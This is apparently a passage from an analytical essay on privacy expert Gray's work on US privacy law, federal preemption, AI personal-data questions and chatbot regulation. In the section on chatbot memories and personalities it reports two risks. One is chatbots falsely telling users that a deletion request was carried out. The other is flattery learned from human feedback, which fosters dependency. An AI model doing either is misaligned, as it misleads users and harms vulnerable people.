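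The 2019 version of the Washington Privacy Act had also passed the Senate almost unanimously and failed in the House, according to Noordyke's *Comparing the new Washington Privacy Act to the CCPA* (2020). Another attempt failed in 2021. An opponent of the bill called it the "Bad Washington Privacy Act" in The Nexus of Privacy's *A much more favorable environment, but a lot of complexity* (2023). In 2023 the state passed a narrower law, covering health data, that individuals can enforce in court.

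The bill had more success elsewhere. During the 2019 debate, Noordyke had called it a new model for other states. Virginia adopted much of its structure in 2021 and left enforcement to the attorney general, as Washington's Senate had wanted. Colorado passed a similar law a few months later, and most of the states that followed used the same framework without a general right to sue. EFF was right that the bill would become a template. But the opt-in consent that Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna had valued also spread, giving residents of Virginia and Colorado a protection for sensitive data that California's 2018 law had not given adults.

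### The case for a federal law

In 2020, Gray argued for a federal law partly because it would provide protection and partly because it would allow faster guidance. She reported that American companies and health authorities were confused about what they could legally share. European regulators, by contrast, had a general privacy law to interpret and had issued guidance within weeks. Her sources show that the guidance came quickly, but not that it helped contain the virus.

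Gray wanted the law to generally require express consent for collecting sensitive data, such as health information and precise location. She also wanted it to limit secondary uses and allow for research, with ethical review boards overseeing difficult cases. She did not think clear privacy policies were enough, because people cannot be expected to protect themselves by reading them. She wanted companies to have to minimize the data they collected and consider privacy from the start of product design.

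On state laws, Gray wrote of "the need for uniform standards", so that people could understand their rights and businesses could work across state lines. In an example she gave Senator Shelley Moore Capito, one state might allow scientific research on personal data freely, another might require each person's consent, and a third might require an ethics board's approval. A company with data from millions of phones may not know which state each phone belongs to, and therefore which rule to follow. Collecting more information to find out would make the data more identifiable.

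This argument favors preemption, since a federal minimum that states could exceed would leave the differences in place. But Gray took no position on preemption or private lawsuits in her answers. She called for "strong enforcement" without saying whether individuals should have a part in it. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked her about an advertising industry proposal with broad preemption, which Freund had recommended to the committee, but this was one of the seven questions she left unanswered. Calo was a little more forthcoming, writing that whether a federal law would improve on the states' efforts would depend on how strong it was and how much a single rule improved compliance.

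Gray instead stressed what the parties had in common. She praised the transparency rules in both Wicker's draft bill and a rival bill from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and supported their requirement that larger companies appoint a privacy officer. She avoided the questions that divided the two bills. Wicker's draft would have overridden state laws and barred private suits, while Cantwell's would have allowed suits and let states pass stricter laws. Gray's approach helped show senators how much they already agreed on, but it gave them little help with the disagreements that were holding up a law.

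Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. As a compromise, the bill would have preempted most state privacy laws, with some exceptions, and given people a limited right to sue. California's leaders objected to losing their own law, and the full House never voted on the bill. Cantwell and the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers proposed a similar compromise in 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act, but the House committee canceled its vote in June. In late 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and preemption was again in dispute over the SECURE Data Act, the House bill that EPIC opposed. Many states had passed their own laws by then, so a preemptive federal law would displace far more than the single California statute that existed when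 Gray wrote to the Senate.

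## The move to artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Some state privacy laws passed after 2020 already regulated AI in part. Virginia and Colorado let residents opt out of profiling when a company uses it for decisions with serious consequences. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's health or reliability. A company whose software screens apartment applicants could therefore have duties under a privacy law even if no AI law applied to it.

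In 2025 privacy law became the main route for general rules on automated decisions. Colorado had passed a separate law on "high-risk" AI in 2024, but Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that no state passed anything as broad the next year. California, Connecticut and New Jersey used their privacy laws instead. New Jersey's draft rules would make companies disclose what data an automated profiling system uses, what kinds of decisions it makes, any evaluations of its accuracy or bias, and how to opt out.

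Developers also train AI systems on personal data, and users supply more of it in conversation. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) reports that regulators apply familiar privacy principles to all this, and concludes that "there is no AI exceptionalism". But Hahn and Alva think AI makes the principles harder to put into practice. An AI agent that acts for a user may choose for itself what data to look at, take more than the task requires and carry it from one setting to another. This makes it difficult to apply purpose limitation, which Gray had urged the Senate to adopt for location data.

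### Her change of post

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was working on AI well before Gray moved to the subject. Brenda Leong, its director of AI and ethics, had submitted a statement to a House task force on AI in financial services, according to FPF's *The FPF Center for Artificial Intelligence*. FPF's Center for Artificial Intelligence, which works on AI policy, regulation and governance, was new in the summer of 2024. Anne J. Flanagan headed it at the time, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI*. FPF also set up a council of outside experts to support the Center. The founding members FPF named included a former Brazilian state secretary for digital rights, a principal at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

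Gray was probably still in US policy when the Center opened. Her IAPP page still has her US policy title, and the latest event it lists is a 2024 conference panel she moderated on advertising and privacy-enhancing technologies. The page also lists her AI governance certification (AIGP), so she may have earned it before she changed posts. She had her AI title by September 2025, when it appeared on the title page of an issue brief.

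Flanagan was not on the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) staff list that December. Gray had the most senior AI title on it, above Jameson Spivack, the deputy director for AI, and Daniel Berrick, a senior policy counsel. This suggests that she now runs the Center, though her profile does not call her its head. The profile gives few details of the job. It mentions that she supports FPF's US consumer privacy work and its education of policymakers, and its list of selected publications ends in 2020.

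Tatiana Rice, who took over Gray's work on legislation, leads a team that covers AI bills, privacy and children's online safety, because the three overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gives the example of a child safety law that relies on biometric age checks. Much of FPF's work on AI law therefore comes from Rice's team.

### Whether a language model contains personal data

Gray has published very little on AI under her own name. She co-wrote a blog post in 2024 and a 2025 issue brief that also ran as a blog series. She does not appear to have published anything on AI as sole author, testified about it or given a press interview about it.

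The 2024 post, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, concerned AB 1008, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28. It amended the state's privacy statute so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Francis, Do and Gray asked whether the amendment covered a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or only the text it produces.

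A company can find and delete one person's record in a customer database, but an LLM has no such record. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. When asked for Tom Cruise's birthday, the model can produce the date from statistical relationships among pieces of text, without looking anything up.

The answer affects what a company must do when someone asks it to delete her data. If only the training data and the outputs count, the company can remove her details from the training data and install a filter that stops the model from revealing them. If the model itself contains her data, the filter may not be enough. Using a filter also means keeping the details she asked the company to delete, so that the filter can recognize and block them. Researchers were working on ways to make a trained model "unlearn"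 information, but Francis and colleagues thought this work was at an early stage. They added that anyone who bought or licensed a model containing personal data might take on the same duties as the buyer of a large database.

California's legislators had left the question open. An earlier draft of AB 1008 mentioned "model weights", but the final text refers to AI "systems" and does not define them. A legislative analysis suggested that companies could comply by filtering, by leaving the person out of the training data, or by changing the model so it no longer revealed the information. Francis, Do and Gray took this as a sign that the drafters cared mainly about outputs. The state's privacy agency had not settled the question either. Mahoney (2024) told the agency's board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* that the bill would "reiterate"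 the existing definition.

European opinion was divided on whether an AI model contains personal data. The data protection authority in Hamburg argued that training turns text into abstract numbers that no longer relate to particular people, and Denmark's regulator also assumed that a model is not personal data. The technology lawyer David Rosenthal thought it depended on the user. In his view, a model holds personal data for anyone who can reasonably be expected to get information about an identifiable person out of it.

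Hamburg also pointed out that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from a model. That is a poor reason to refuse a deletion request, because a woman who wants her address removed does not care whether the rest of the dataset can be recovered. By 2021, researchers had shown that attackers could extract some training text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, took a middle position, saying that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge case by case.

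Francis, Do and Gray wanted regulators and technical experts to work out a shared understanding before they would take a side. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had gone slightly further in a letter to Newsom on September 11, which Francis and Do signed without Gray. *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) warned that applying deletion rights to models "could disincentivize AI model development in California". The later post by all three does not repeat that warning, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Gray. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has since taken the firmer position that the privacy risk comes mainly from outputs and how people use them.

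### Chatbots with memories and personalities

Gray's longest work on AI is the issue brief *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), which distinguished personality from personalization, two trends in chatbots that people often discussed together. Berrick and Gray also presented the distinction in a four-part Future of Privacy Forum blog series, *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, with examples from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

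| | Personalization | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The system adapts to a user's preferences, behavior, history or context | The system has human-like traits, such as humor, warmth or a backstory |
| Example | Meta AI remembers that a user is vegan and can use this in later recipe suggestions | ChatGPT offers nine voices, each with its own character |
| Main risks | Exposure of intimate data, revealing inferences, addiction, reinforcement of the user's biases | Delusions that flattery encourages, emotional dependency, oversharing, imitation of real people |
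| Possible safeguards | Opt-in consent, limits on how long companies keep data, processing on the user's device | Notices that the chatbot is not human, pushback against harmful beliefs, time limits |

A chatbot can seem to know someone without any change to the underlying model. The software may include earlier messages in the text the model receives with each new question, or save facts separately and retrieve the relevant ones later. A company can delete a saved fact more easily than it can remove something from a trained model, but if it has also used the conversation for training, the AB 1008 problem still applies. Berrick and Gray recommended testing whether a deleted memory had been erased or only temporarily suppressed. They also warned that a chatbot might wrongly tell a user that it had carried out a deletion request.

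Separating the two trends is useful because a chatbot with a strong personality can do harm without keeping data about its users. A companion that flatters everyone might make a lonely person dependent on it from the first conversation. Privacy law, which deals with the collection and use of personal data, offers little protection against that. Berrick and Gray saw chatbots also testing the limits of product liability and consumer protection law.

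They traced some of the flattery to training on human feedback, which can reward a chatbot for pleasing people when it should challenge them. Memory can make this worse. According to the Future of Privacy Forum post on risks, a friendly manner leads people to confide in a chatbot, and what it remembers then gives them the impression that it understands and cares about them.

Several of their suggestions resemble Gray's earlier work. Processing data on the device had been a theme of *Always On*, and the possibility that police might want chatbot profiles recalls her concern about government purchases of location data. In the Future of Privacy Forum post on safeguards, they cautioned that "it is not clear that personalized AI systems can, or should" copy the ad-funded model of the early internet. This is more skeptical than anything in the 2015 paper on tracking across devices, but because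 Berrick co-wrote the post, it is impossible to tell whose doubt it was.

The brief is stronger on classifying problems than on recommending solutions. Its safeguards are mostly options for companies, and some conflict with one another. Time limits for children, for example, may require age checks that create new privacy risks. Processing data on the user's device may be impossible for a chatbot that needs long conversation histories or complex reasoning.

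### What the states were passing

In 2025, Gray's FPF colleagues Gluck, Do and Rice tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' use of AI. By October, when their report came out, twenty bills with direct implications for industry had passed, though nine still awaited a governor's decision. *The State of State AI* (2025), FPF's summary of the report, described a move away from sweeping laws toward narrower ones based on disclosure. Eight of the new laws and regulations required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system or subject to its decisions.

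Gluck and colleagues wondered whether these notices would repeat the failures of privacy policies, which leave people to protect themselves. Gray had made that criticism of privacy policies in 2020. She and Berrick still recommended prominent notices that a chatbot is not human, along with other safeguards.

Chatbots attracted much more attention the next year. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. Five states had passed chatbot laws in 2025. FPF credited Rafal Fryc, a legislation intern, with the research. Fryc also co-authored the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), a running list of the bills that had passed at least one chamber.

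About half the bills dealt with companion chatbots, and legislators disagreed over how to define them. California's law covers systems that can simulate a social relationship, which is close to what Berrick and Gray meant by personality. Under New York's law, one factor is whether a system keeps information about a user between sessions, which is a form of personalization. California's law might therefore cover a chatbot that simulates a relationship but has no memory between sessions, while New York's might not.

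Nearly every bill required a notice that the chatbot was not human, and many required the chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. None limited the length of sessions, one of the measures Berrick and Gray had suggested.

### The lawmakers' working group

FPF's working group of state lawmakers began in 2023, when several lawmakers asked FPF to arrange neutral discussions about AI with experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*. By October 2024 it had members from more than 45 states. Some meetings included outside experts, and some were only for lawmakers and their staff. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired a steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and Maureen Mahoney, the California privacy official who wrote the AB 1008 memo. That December the group argued for state AI laws in an open letter,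 IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024).

Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, made the most prominent attack in February 2025. In an opinion article for Fox News (2025), he accused FPF of "drafting state bills" that copied President Biden's AI policy. He wrote that sponsors connected to FPF had introduced nearly identical bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado, and that federal agencies had committed almost $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years. Lonsdale, who had a financial interest as a startup investor, also argued that the cost of complying would protect large technology companies from startups.

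Polonetsky announced the withdrawal on February 25, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) that the federal money supported privacy technology and training on international data transfers. He denied that FPF wanted European-style regulation in the states and argued that the group could help prevent conflicting state laws. He pointed out that the Texas bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with a conservative think tank.

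The steering committee included a legislator from each of the four states that Lonsdale named, so the group was connected to the bills, but he gave no evidence that FPF had drafted any of them. Polonetsky's specific denial of involvement covered only the Texas bill. Senator Cruz wrote in his April letter for the Senate Commerce Committee that FPF had refused to name members outside the steering committee. That secrecy, along with the closed meetings, made it hard for outsiders to check FPF's claim to be neutral.

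The group continued without FPF. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, reported that Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy took over as convener. In summer 2025, the steering committee joined others in objecting to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

Gray has no documented role in the working group or the withdrawal, though she may have been involved while she was still in US policy. Rice spoke for FPF when it announced the group's expansion in October 2024.
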